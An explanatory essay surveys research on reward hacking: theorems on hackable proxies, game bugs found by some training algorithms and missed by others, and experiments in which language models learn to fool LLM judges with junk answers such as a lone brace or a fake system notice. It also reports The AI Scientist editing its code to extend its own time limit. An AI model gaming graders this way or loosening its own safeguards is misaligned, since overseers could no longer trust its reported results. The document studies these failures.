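# When strong optimization leaves exploits unfound and safeguards hold

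## The claim that optimization finds flaws, and what counts against it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A single run may include tens of thousands of attempts or far more. Over the run, the algorithm changes the system's policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action or answer, such as every button a game-playing program could press or every reply a language model could write.

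People who write scoring rules rarely manage to specify exactly what they want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. The score measures visible clutter, so the robot can lower it by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. The clutter score is a proxy reward, which training uses as a stand-in for what the designers want. Earning proxy reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with a real case, in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

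A safeguard is anything designers put in place to stop a system or person from doing something the designers have ruled out, such as a password check, a time limit, or a sandbox that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Dharna and colleagues describe an automated research system called The AI Scientist, which ran its experiments under a two-hour limit. After one experiment hit the limit, the system edited its own code to extend the limit to four hours. Getting past a safeguard is closely related to gaming a score, so "exploit" here means any way of doing either that the designers did not intend.

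### Three strengths of the claim

From cases like these, people often conclude that any strong optimizer will find the flaws in whatever it works against or within. That can mean at least three things:

1. An exploit exists somewhere among the behaviours open to the system.
2. A strong enough search will find it eventually.
3. Training, as people actually run it, finds it reliably.

Call them existence, eventual discovery and reliable discovery. They need different evidence, and arguments about AI safety often slide from one to another.

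Skalse and colleagues have a theorem supporting the claim that exploits exist. The argument that strong optimization will eventually find them comes from computer security. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives the example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. About 10^2400 inputs are possible, and suppose 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Random inputs at a billion per second will not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may still find one. The security expert in the dialogue adds that malice matters less than selection, since any process that selects hard for an outcome can push a program into states that accident would never reach. The dialogue concludes that AI designers should build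 systems that never run a harmful search, rather than count on such a search finding nothing.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, applies the idea to patching. In its example, an AI with the goal of human happiness starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for heroin. As the system gets a little smarter and finds more options, it moves on to cocaine, then to a new drug on nobody's list, then to paying humans to administer the heroin. Each patch blocks one strategy but leaves the most similar one open. The article limits this claim to cases where the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the space of options is too rich for anyone to list, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they value. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check all the other squares.

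The claim that optimization reliably discovers flaws is the hardest to find stated explicitly. Dharna and colleagues come closest when they call models trained with reinforcement learning "exceptionally prone to discovering behaviors that hack the objective". Their evidence is 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. In one of the stronger examples, simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for speed grew tall and fell over, which counts as moving fast, and reinforcement learning later produced closely related tricks in a different simulator. An exploit that turns up under unrelated methods is probably easy to find. But the collection doesn't show how often optimization finds exploits, because people don't submit anecdotes about systems that behaved as intended.

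One early experiment makes it possible to calculate how often reward hacking occurred. Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and then optimized them. According to Skalse and colleagues, this led to reward hacking in five. Hacking was therefore common, but four of the nine settings had none.

### What the theorems prove

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rewards put some pair of policies in opposite order. Write J for the total reward that a policy can expect. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

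J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

so that a move from π to π′ looks like progress and is a loss.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner asks only for the attic, cleaning it earns 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, though the owner values the first plan at 1 and the second at 2. The proxy reverses the owner's ranking of the two plans, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the owner asks for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never reverses the owner's ranking of any two cleaning plans, so it is safe even though it leaves out the kitchen.

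That safety disappears once the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 90% of the time, while another cleans the attic 80% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.9 to 0.8, even though its true value is lower, 0.9 to 1.8.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Their result covers any set of policies with volume, meaning the set contains a policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. A proxy is unhackable on such a set only if the proxy or the true reward is constant, or if both rank every policy identically. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because both sets still have volume.

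*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a geometric reason. At each policy, each of two rewards has a direction of steepest improvement. If the two directions differ anywhere, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. If they agree everywhere, the two rewards rank all policies alike. The same argument applies to an agent that plans inside a learned simulation of its surroundings. Unless the simulation ranks policies exactly as reality does, or all policies are equally good in one of the two, the simulation will reverse the order of some pair of policies.

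Skalse and colleagues showed that when the set of policies is finite, every true reward has some proxy that cannot be hacked and is neither constant nor equivalent to that reward. The 2026 paper had to add a condition that rules out a degenerate case, and found no matching guarantee for learned simulations. The existence of a safe proxy also does little to help a designer who has already picked a different one.

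So the existence of exploits is close to settled for this definition and for environments with finitely many states and actions. But the definition counts a reversal of any size, anywhere. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also works out how large a reversal can get. If rewards run from 0 to 1 per step and the effective planning horizon is ten steps, a policy's total lies between 0 and 10. If the simulation's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.0001 (in total variation distance), no two policies can swap rank with a gap above 0.01 under both the simulation and reality. With a horizon of a hundred steps, the limit is 1 on a scale that runs to 100. Reversals this small count as exploits under the theorem, but few engineers would care about them.

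The answer can change under other definitions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as a learned policy doing well by the proxy and badly by the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the formal version, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The randomizing robot passes that comparison. If it starts from the policy worth 1.8, maximizing the proxy leads it to always clean the attic and the bedroom, which is worth at least 2.

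### Why existence does not entail discovery

The theorems concern pairs of policies, not the route that training takes between them. Skalse and colleagues reasonably made no assumption about that route, since nobody understands it well, but they acknowledge that hackability is therefore "far from a guarantee of hacking". Many of the reversals that their definition counts involve behaviour that training would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, earning a poor dishwashing score and an enormous true reward. That possibility makes the two rewards a hackable pair, even though training will not produce such a robot.

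Training also differs from the attacker in MIRI's dialogue. The attacker reads the program and works out where it breaks. The usual kind of reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the policy has already produced and that the scoring rule has already rewarded. An exploit that the policy never tries cannot earn anything, however generously the rule would have paid for it. (The contrast weakens when the policy is a capable language model, which may be able to read the scoring code and reason about it.)

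Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how wide the gap can be between the exploits that exist and those that training finds. They trained a small language model on maths problems and used other language models to judge its answers. Some of these judges accept junk, such as a lone opening brace, as a correct solution. Yet of 174,760 answers the model wrote before training, only 19 fell into any of the 14 junk categories under study. Three control runs against the most easily fooled judge each went through 300 training steps without exploitation. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on some examples of junk, exploitation followed in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. Exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step, largely separated the runs that led to exploitation from those that did not.

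### What a real counterexample needs

A training run that ends without an exploit proves little on its own, because the scoring rule may simply have been good. It counts as a missed exploit only if someone has shown that an exploit existed and was available, meaning that it lay within the system's permitted actions. An available exploit may still require actions the system is unlikely to take. For example, any language model can answer a maths problem with a brace, but the one that Lyu and colleagues trained almost never did.

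The search must also have been strong, and how strong depends on which claim is being tested. Each of those control runs drew 76,800 answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The runs are fair evidence against the claim that optimization reliably finds flaws, at least for training at that scale. They are almost no evidence against the claim that it eventually finds them, because a defender can always ask for a larger model and a longer run. If a rival method found the same exploit with similar effort, it is hard to argue that the search was too weak to count.

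A lack of recorded exploits also counts against the claim only if somebody looked for them. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of a simulated claw that learned to hover between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, so that the person scoring it from the screen believed it had succeeded. A record based on that person's scores would show no exploit. Lyu and colleagues guarded against this with automatic detectors for each kind of junk and a separate answer checker whose results were not used to reward the policy.

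Some systems hold because a search missed their flaws, but a system may also hold because it has no flaw of the relevant kind, and then the attacker's strength hardly matters. The expert in MIRI's dialogue remarks that a cleverer enemy gains nothing if a program has no way to misbehave, since "it's not an arm-wrestling contest". Her example is the password file. Instead of hiding the file better, a designer can store only a one-way hash of each password, so that a thief who reads the file still has nothing the system will accept. The hash removes this route of attack but not others, since people still choose easily guessed passwords.

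When an optimizer finds no flaw, either none exists or the optimizer missed it, and a better optimizer may find a missed one. Skalse and colleagues cite Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that many researchers had trained before improved optimization produced a cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator.

The cases that count against the claim fall on both sides of this line. In the following cases, an exploit was missed or left unused. Some learning algorithms found a scoring bug in the Atari game Q\*bert, and others missed it. Coding models that could have tampered with their tests learned to write the program instead. A KL penalty, a training term that penalizes moving away from the starting point, kept some policies near ordinary behaviour and so away from errors in a learned reward. Some language-model agents saw a shortcut and did not use it.

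Formally verified software comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a written specification. Within the limits of that specification and the proof's assumptions, it is the closest thing to a safeguard with no flaw to find. Other safeguards have survived long attack without a proof, and nobody knows whether they have no flaws or just none that have been found. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* takes the cautious view, familiar from cryptography, that a history of failed attacks is "just a probabilistic argument" that the next one will fail too.

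## Game bugs that some learning algorithms found and others missed

In 2018, an optimization method from the 1970s found a scoring bug in the Atari game Q\*bert that nobody had reported before, although researchers had been training programs on the game for years. The evidence that other algorithms missed the bug is weaker than it first appears, so the case may not show that one algorithm can find an exploit that others, with the same joystick moves available, never find.

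### The Q\*bert bug

The player in Q\*bert hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colours to finish a level while enemies give chase. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it from the screen image. They used canonical evolution strategies (ES), which works directly on a network's parameters, in this case about 1.7 million adjustable numbers:

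1. Start from a random set of parameters.
2. Make 798 copies and add different random noise to each.
3. Let every copy play one episode and record its score.
4. Keep the noise from the 50 best copies and discard the rest.
5. Shift the parameters by a weighted average of those 50 sets of noise, then go back to step 2.

The copy ranked j gets a weight proportional to log(50.5) − log(j), so the best copy supplies about 8% of the shift. The method compares only whole episodes, without tracking which moves earned the points.

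The researchers did three training runs per game, each on 400 processors for ten hours. They also saved an early version of each network after two hours or a billion frames of play, whichever came first. Episodes could last up to 25,000 decisions and continued after a lost life.

In Q\*bert, training produced two odd tricks. In one, the agent baits an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with the player's character and scores points for the kill. The February 2018 preprint of *Back to Basics* described the agent as losing a life each time and earning enough points to win it back. The conference version instead concluded that the game fails to count the jump as a lost life, which is a known bug. The agent can repeat the trick indefinitely.

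In the other trick, which was new, the agent finishes the first level with a particular sequence of jumps. The platforms then start to blink, the game does not move on to the next level, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the episode runs out of time. The researchers could not explain why. Someone has since reproduced the bug on an original Atari console, so the fault is in the game, not in the software the researchers used to run it.

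Even the network that had learned the trick usually failed to carry it out. The researchers tested it in 30 games, each starting with a random pause of up to 30 moves, and 22 of them ended with a low score. The other eight games contributed nearly all the points behind its average score of 263,242.

The table gives average Q\*bert scores for canonical ES and for Chrabaszcz and colleagues' re-implementation of a newer variant from OpenAI. The three runs in each column are sorted by score, so a row does not follow one run over time.

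| Run | OpenAI variant, early | Canonical ES, early | OpenAI variant, full training | Canonical ES, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,275 | 8,000 | 12,775 | 263,242 |
| Middle | 1,400 | 6,625 | 5,075 | 16,673 |
| Worst | 1,250 | 5,850 | 4,300 | 5,137 |

OpenAI's own published score for the game, after a comparable early stage of training, was 147.5.

### Did other algorithms really miss it?

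Watching other agents play would be the most direct way to check whether they missed the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe no inspection of reinforcement-learning agents playing Q\*bert, and their table has no scores for such agents. They write that visual comparison revealed significant differences between ES and reinforcement learning, but the one specific comparison they describe is in Breakout, where both kinds of agent learn to shoot the ball through a hole in the wall. They call their own scores unprecedented, which implies that earlier published ones were lower. So for an algorithm like the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate how many points each action will bring, the claim that it missed the bug is an inference from lower scores.

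A low average score is fairly good evidence that an agent was not exploiting the blinking-platform bug. A single success in 30 games would add roughly 30,000 points to an agent's average, so an agent averaging 12,775 cannot be triggering the bug regularly. It may still have found the bug by chance in training and failed to repeat it, which a final score would not show. Scores are much weaker evidence about the jumping trick, because an agent could use it occasionally without its score standing out.

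Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared only the two ES variants under matched conditions, with three runs of each. Canonical ES found the bug in one run, and OpenAI's variant found it in none. If both methods were equally likely to find it, a single success among the six runs would come from canonical ES half the time. The firmer finding is that canonical ES, with the same settings, found the bug in one run and missed it in two others.

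### Candidate explanations

Canonical ES was not consistently the stronger optimizer. Across eight games, it did significantly better than OpenAI's variant in 9 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 7. Although ES found an obscure bug in one game, it often failed to learn a basic part of another. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most ES runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out.

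One possible explanation is that the algorithms add randomness in different places. DQN explores by occasionally replacing its chosen action with a random one. If a trick needs ten unusual moves in a row, and each has a one-in-fifty chance of coming up at random, the whole sequence occurs about once in 10^17 attempts. ES instead adds noise to the parameters, which lasts for the whole episode and can change all ten moves together. Chrabaszcz and colleagues cite work by Plappert and colleagues in which parameter noise improved exploration in reinforcement learning, but that result concerns exploration in general. Parameter noise also can't explain the gap between the two ES variants, since both use it.

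Those two variants treat a rare success differently. OpenAI's variant uses the ranks of all its noisy copies, while the canonical method discards all but the top 50. That could help canonical ES hold on to an unusual high-scoring episode, but the paper does not test this.

Reward clipping may also explain why some algorithms missed the bug. Atari systems sometimes cap each reward, so a large reward counts no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and they think this made their agents pay more attention to valuable targets, such as the bonus ship in Space Invaders. But their method ranks episodes, so a million-point episode has no more influence than one that comes first by ten points. A system that clips rewards would also still collect a large total from the bug if the blinking platforms give many small rewards.

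Many reinforcement-learning algorithms discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per decision, a point that arrives 500 decisions later counts for less than 1% of its value. An agent has to finish the first level of Q\*bert before the bug yields any points, so discounting could weaken the learning signal for the moves that set it up. ES compares total scores, so later points count in full.

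Some versions of the Atari test software randomly repeat the player's last action, which would spoil a trick that needs exact timing. The Q\*bert runs probably did not include these repeats, because every early network in the table got an identical score in all 30 of its test games, which would be very unlikely with them. If a short pause at the start made the trick fail most of the time, random repeats throughout the game would probably have made it even harder to learn.

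Of the possible explanations, the published runs really test only training time and luck. None of the canonical runs showed the bug at the early checkpoint, so a study that stopped there would have missed it. Longer training was not enough, since two of the three runs still did not show it at the end. *Back to Basics* does not vary parameter noise, clipping, discounting or random repeats one at a time to see whether the bug appears, so their role remains a guess.

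### When the set-up decides what training finds

Training time also mattered in hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders earned a point whenever all of them were out of the seekers' sight and lost one otherwise, and seekers earned the reverse. Neither team earned points directly for using the boxes or ramps.

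The agents went through six stages. They began by running and chasing, and after about 25 million episodes the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in. The hiders soon began dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them, and the researchers expected that to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, using the ramp to climb onto the box, and surfing it to the shelter. This works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it is off the ground, and a box that it is holding moves with it. In the sixth stage, the hiders locked all the boxes as well.

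Agents in the standard set-up learned ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, and box surfing took nearly three times as much training. Baker and colleagues also varied the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update. Halving it from 64,000 to 32,000 barely changed the number of episodes needed for ramp defence, but at 16,000 and 8,000 training never converged. The researchers measured ramp defence rather than surfing in this experiment, so it does not directly show that agents trained with small batches miss the exploit. Still, surfing starts from a ramp locked far from the shelter, and agents that never reach ramp defence have little reason to learn it. Agents also went through fewer stages when the researchers randomized the playground less.

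An easier exploit can also keep a learning algorithm from finding a harder one. Dharna and colleagues recount that early builds of the playground had no boundary, so the hiders always won by picking up a wall and running away behind it forever. The contest over ramps and boxes developed only after the researchers closed off the space.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, rebuilt the game with flying agents and a batch size of 3,072. They report chasing and shelter-building, but they rewarded hiders directly for blocking doors and windows. They also left out ramps because flying agents don't need them. Their study therefore cannot show whether box surfing would appear again.

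In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, learning algorithms had difficulty getting far enough for bugs to matter. Before earning any points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites a DQN agent with random exploration that scored zero after 200 million frames. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent given a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations had seen 15 of the first level's 24 rooms after 50 million frames, while the same kind of agent without the bonus had seen two.

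*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method that records the places it has reached, returns to one and explores from there. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the highest-scoring route used a little-known bug called the treasure room curse. An agent stuck on a score of zero had no chance of finding it. The researchers removed the routes that used the bug before training the final policies, so that it would not inflate the scores. Someone who saw only the final scores could wrongly conclude that the search had missed the bug.

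More powerful search has kept turning up flaws in the same game. In *First return, then explore* (2020), a successor to Go-Explore scored over a million points, which overflowed the game's counter, and the Atari software recorded the change as a loss of a million. No earlier agent had scored highly enough to cause this. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports another bug, in a room that appears on every level. An agent that carries a key and jumps from a rope onto a particular platform loses the key but collects a reward. Since the key in the first room eventually reappears, the agent can repeat this forever and never leave the level. Nobody had documented the bug before, despite years of work on the game, which is one of the field's standard tests. As with Q\*bert, though, earlier agents may have triggered it.

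These are old games, and most of the agents that played them learned from scratch. An agent that starts with human knowledge may search differently, and Dharna and colleagues describe cases that support opposite conclusions.

Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used a language model's judgments of progress to reward an agent in NetHack, a dungeon game. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and the agent succeeded an unprecedented 40% of the time. But it had mostly stayed on the first level, hunting for a yellow mold to kill and eat. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which make every monster keep changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code counted this as success. According to Dharna and colleagues, earlier algorithms had not found the trick. This is plausible because those algorithms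 often failed the task, and the trick would have counted as success. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that the language model's guidance had led the agent to explore more deeply and so reach rarer parts of the game.

Prior knowledge had the opposite effect in Minecraft. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model to imitate people in online videos of the game, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make tools. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being made. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it, so the model learned to collect such items and never made a pickaxe.

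The researchers also tried a version that had trained only on the first few minutes of human games, when players nearly always make basic tools properly. Reinforcement learning from that starting point did not lead to the phantom items, even though the glitch was still there. The researchers hypothesize that this version already had a strong habit of gathering materials and crafting correctly, which made it less likely to start exploiting the glitch. Once it could make real tools, it also had less to gain from the glitch, because phantom items cannot be used to obtain anything more valuable.

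## Why a loophole must be sampled before training can exploit it

In Minecraft, a model that had mostly seen people craft tools properly never started using the phantom items, and the researchers could only guess why. Such guesses are easier to test with language models, because researchers can sample a model thousands of times before training and count how often it produces an exploit.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and if it rejected the answer, a second language model judged whether it matched the correct one. With a small version of DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the rewards stayed close to those of GPT-4o, a stronger model that the researchers used as an independent grader. Fine-tuning the judge for the task made it more accurate, but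 after about 450 training steps, the model being trained was collecting rewards from the fine-tuned judge for a lone opening brace or long stretches of gibberish, and its real performance collapsed.

The original judge was easy to fool too. When Huang and colleagues fed junk directly to both judges, the original accepted 24% of answers made of empty symbols, and the fine-tuned judge accepted 30%. The original also accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned judge did. So training had missed an available exploit. They suspected that their policy was too weak to use it, but the same starting policy did exploit the fine-tuned judge, so weakness can't be the whole explanation.

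### How often an exploit earns a reward

Huang and colleagues trained their policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for teaching language models to reason. It works like this:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. The judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
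4. It adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated policy moves on to new problems.

If all eight answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. An answer that never appears in any group never gets an advantage, although its probability may still change as training shifts the probabilities of similar answers.

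This makes it possible to work out how often an exploit will earn a reward. Suppose the policy writes N answers per training step and a fraction p of them contain some junk pattern. This fraction is the pattern's propensity. If the judge accepts the pattern at a false-positive rate f, then

exposure = N × p × f

is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. For example, with 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. Feeding junk to a judge, as Huang and colleagues did, measures only f.

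### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which exploit a policy will learn. They took 13 junk patterns from Huang and colleagues, including the single word "True" and a fake system notice telling the judge to accept. They added a fourteenth, answers that consist only of an opener such as "Thought process:". They measured false-positive rates by giving each of seven judges one fixed example of every pattern on 471 problems. They measured propensities by sampling each starting policy 4,000 times on each set of problems.

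The researchers' small policy almost never produced junk by itself, so they had to plant it. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with junk. Each junk pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers made three versions of the policy and rotated these rates among the patterns, so that each pattern appeared at every rate once. This let them change how often the policy produced a pattern while the judge's vulnerability to it stayed the same.

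Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main experiments, each with 300 training steps of 256 answers and no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. Twenty-four covered every combination of four of the judges, the three versions of the policy, and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Another nine tested the remaining three judges on hard problems, and the last three were controls without planted junk. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers on test problems had risen by five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

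The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs it ranked highest on neither measure, but had the highest product of the two.

The false-positive rate does better at predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. Across the 24 runs with the first four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one about 94% of the time, and higher exposure about 97% of the time. The 12 successes are also not fully independent, because all the seeded runs started from the same three versions of the policy.

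In the main runs, training exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step. A cut-off chosen after the fact is weak evidence on its own, but Lyu and colleagues also tested this one, which came from the first four judges, on three judges they had held back. It correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with the held-back judges.

They also ran both judges that had puzzled Huang and colleagues. On hard problems, their policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, and the original on 13%. Huang and colleagues had averaged over many kinds of empty symbols, which hid most of this difference. The original judge may have gone unexploited in their study because it usually rejected the brace, and the junk it did accept was junk the policy rarely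 wrote. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Huang and colleagues measured what their judges accepted but not how often their policy produced it.

### Too rare to reinforce

Before any planting, the policy wrote 19 junk answers out of 174,760, or about one in 9,200. Even if the judge accepted every junk answer, that rate would yield 0.028 rewards per step at 256 answers per step, or about eight in a 300-step run. In the main runs, each exploited pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began. At 0.028 per step, reaching 234 would take about 8,400 steps.

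This estimate assumes a constant rate, but reinforcement should raise it. In the seeded runs, the first patterns to be exploited collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate that their initial exposure implied. There was no sign of growth in the unseeded runs, however. In a separate test against the fine-tuned judge, the unseeded policy produced five junk answers out of 76,800, where a constant rate predicts about eight. Exploitation appeared in all three seeded runs but in none of the three control runs, which used the same judge and problems.

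Other policies may produce more badly formatted or meaningless answers at the start of training. The 7-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues trained found the brace even though nobody had planted anything in it. It was a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and such models often write answers of this kind. Exploitation also began at about step 450, and all of the runs by Lyu and colleagues ended before that point.

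Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward checks in *Checking the Checkers* and described other policies that found exploits without help. In one study, five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. As with Q\*bert, a single run without exploitation would have been poor evidence that the set-up was safe.

The planted junk is the most artificial part of the experiment, though real training data can be contaminated too. In Countdown-Code, a testbed for coding models, fine-tuning data with about 1% cheating examples was enough to cause reward hacking in some models. The other limits are harder to get around, because Lyu and colleagues trained only one small policy on maths problems with whole-number answers, and their detectors looked only for 14 patterns that researchers already knew. A larger policy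 might find an exploit that is not on the list, and researchers can't measure the propensity of a pattern they haven't thought of.

The cut-off of 1.92 probably does not carry over to other set-ups either. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) altered a correct checker for arithmetic problems so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. The result depended on how often the policy used the phrase before training and whether answers with the phrase tended to be better or worse than others. Common phrases that went with worse answers led to collapse, while rarer phrases of this kind faded away even though the checker accepted every answer that contained one.

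The "rarer" phrases the researchers chose still appeared in 5% to 15% of answers. Even at 5%, a phrase would appear in about 13 of the 256 answers per step. Most of these would be wrong at first, which gives an exposure of around ten. So exploits failed to spread even with several times the exposure that was enough in Lyu and colleagues' work. One possible reason is that a phrase inside a long answer shares the credit with everything around it, whereas a lone brace is the entire answer.

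### Patches and takeovers

Arbital's article on patching predicts that blocking one exploit will send a system to the next one. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four of their runs with a rule that rejected one junk pattern. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had originally exploited a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited another pattern, and the patch delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

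The researchers had recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the right pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. Exposure's one miss involved a fake system notice that the judge accepted 30% of the time, when it was already accepting 26% of the policy's answers overall. Because GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group, it only weakly reinforces a pattern that does barely better than average, even if that pattern is rewarded often.

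Planted junk made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, so 14 patterns were competing in an unusually contaminated policy. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose pairs where exposure predicted one pattern and either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other, and dropped one pair before training because this disagreement was too unstable. Choosing pairs this way makes the tests good at separating the predictors, but the tests do not show how often the predictors would disagree in ordinary training.

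In the table, a claim of expertise is an answer such as "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct", and a claim of proof is an assertion that unspecified theorems prove the answer. The percentages are propensity and false-positive rate.

| Pattern exploited first | Exposure | Other planted pattern | Exposure | Exploitation began | Other pattern exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
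| Claim of expertise (2.1%, 61%) | 3.33 | Claim of proof (0.6%, 90%) | 1.35 | Step 60 | Never |
| Claim of expertise (2.2%, 61%) | 3.37 | Claim of proof (0.4%, 90%) | 0.89 | Step 50 | Step 70 |
| Lone brace (2.5%, 69%) | 4.33 | "Thought process:" (0.7%, 86%) | 1.46 | Step 40 | Step 50 |
| Lone brace (2.6%, 69%) | 4.55 | "Thought process:" (0.6%, 86%) | 1.24 | Step 40 | Step 170 |
| Claim of proof (1.4%, 90%) | 3.23 | Fake system notice (1.9%, 30%) | 1.43 | Step 60 | Never |
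| Claim of proof (1.6%, 90%) | 3.66 | Fake system notice (2.0%, 30%) | 1.55 | Step 50 | Never |

Exposure predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. It also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin, though exploitation started early each time, at 62% to 73% of the forecast step.

In three of the runs, the other pattern had replaced the first by step 300. This happened because GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for its group. Early in training, most answers in a group are ordinary attempts, many of them wrong, so several kinds of junk can score above the average. Once the lone brace fills most of the group, the average is close to the brace's own acceptance rate of 69%. Only a pattern that the judge accepts more often, such as "Thought process:", can then become more common, and only if the policy still produces it. In the first run in the table,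 claims of proof had the higher false-positive rate but could not take over because they had already disappeared from the policy's answers.

All three patterns that took over started with an exposure below 1.92. An engineer who audited the policy before training and dismissed everything below that level would have missed the exploit in use by the end.

### Why exploitation needed hard problems

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts before fine-tuning. They saw none on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even for patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4. The judges accepted 14.7% of the junk on both sets, so they were no easier to fool on hard problems.

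What changes is how much a reward is worth. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the eight answers in a group, the average reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1−q)/7). An accepted answer beats the average by 1 − q, so its advantage is

(1 − q) / √(8q(1−q)/7) = √(7(1−q)/(8q)).

If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each of those has an advantage of about 0.35. In the first ten training steps, the judges that were easy to fool accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8.

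A smaller reward alone would only slow exploitation, but the judge also rejects junk some of the time, and each rejection counts against it. On average, GRPO favours a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. The fine-tuned judge accepts a lone brace on 63% of problems. This is about three times the rate for an average answer on hard problems, but no improvement on easy ones, where honest attempts pass about as often. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this difference in acceptance rates, the new score separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones better, at 99% compared with 97% before the adjustment.

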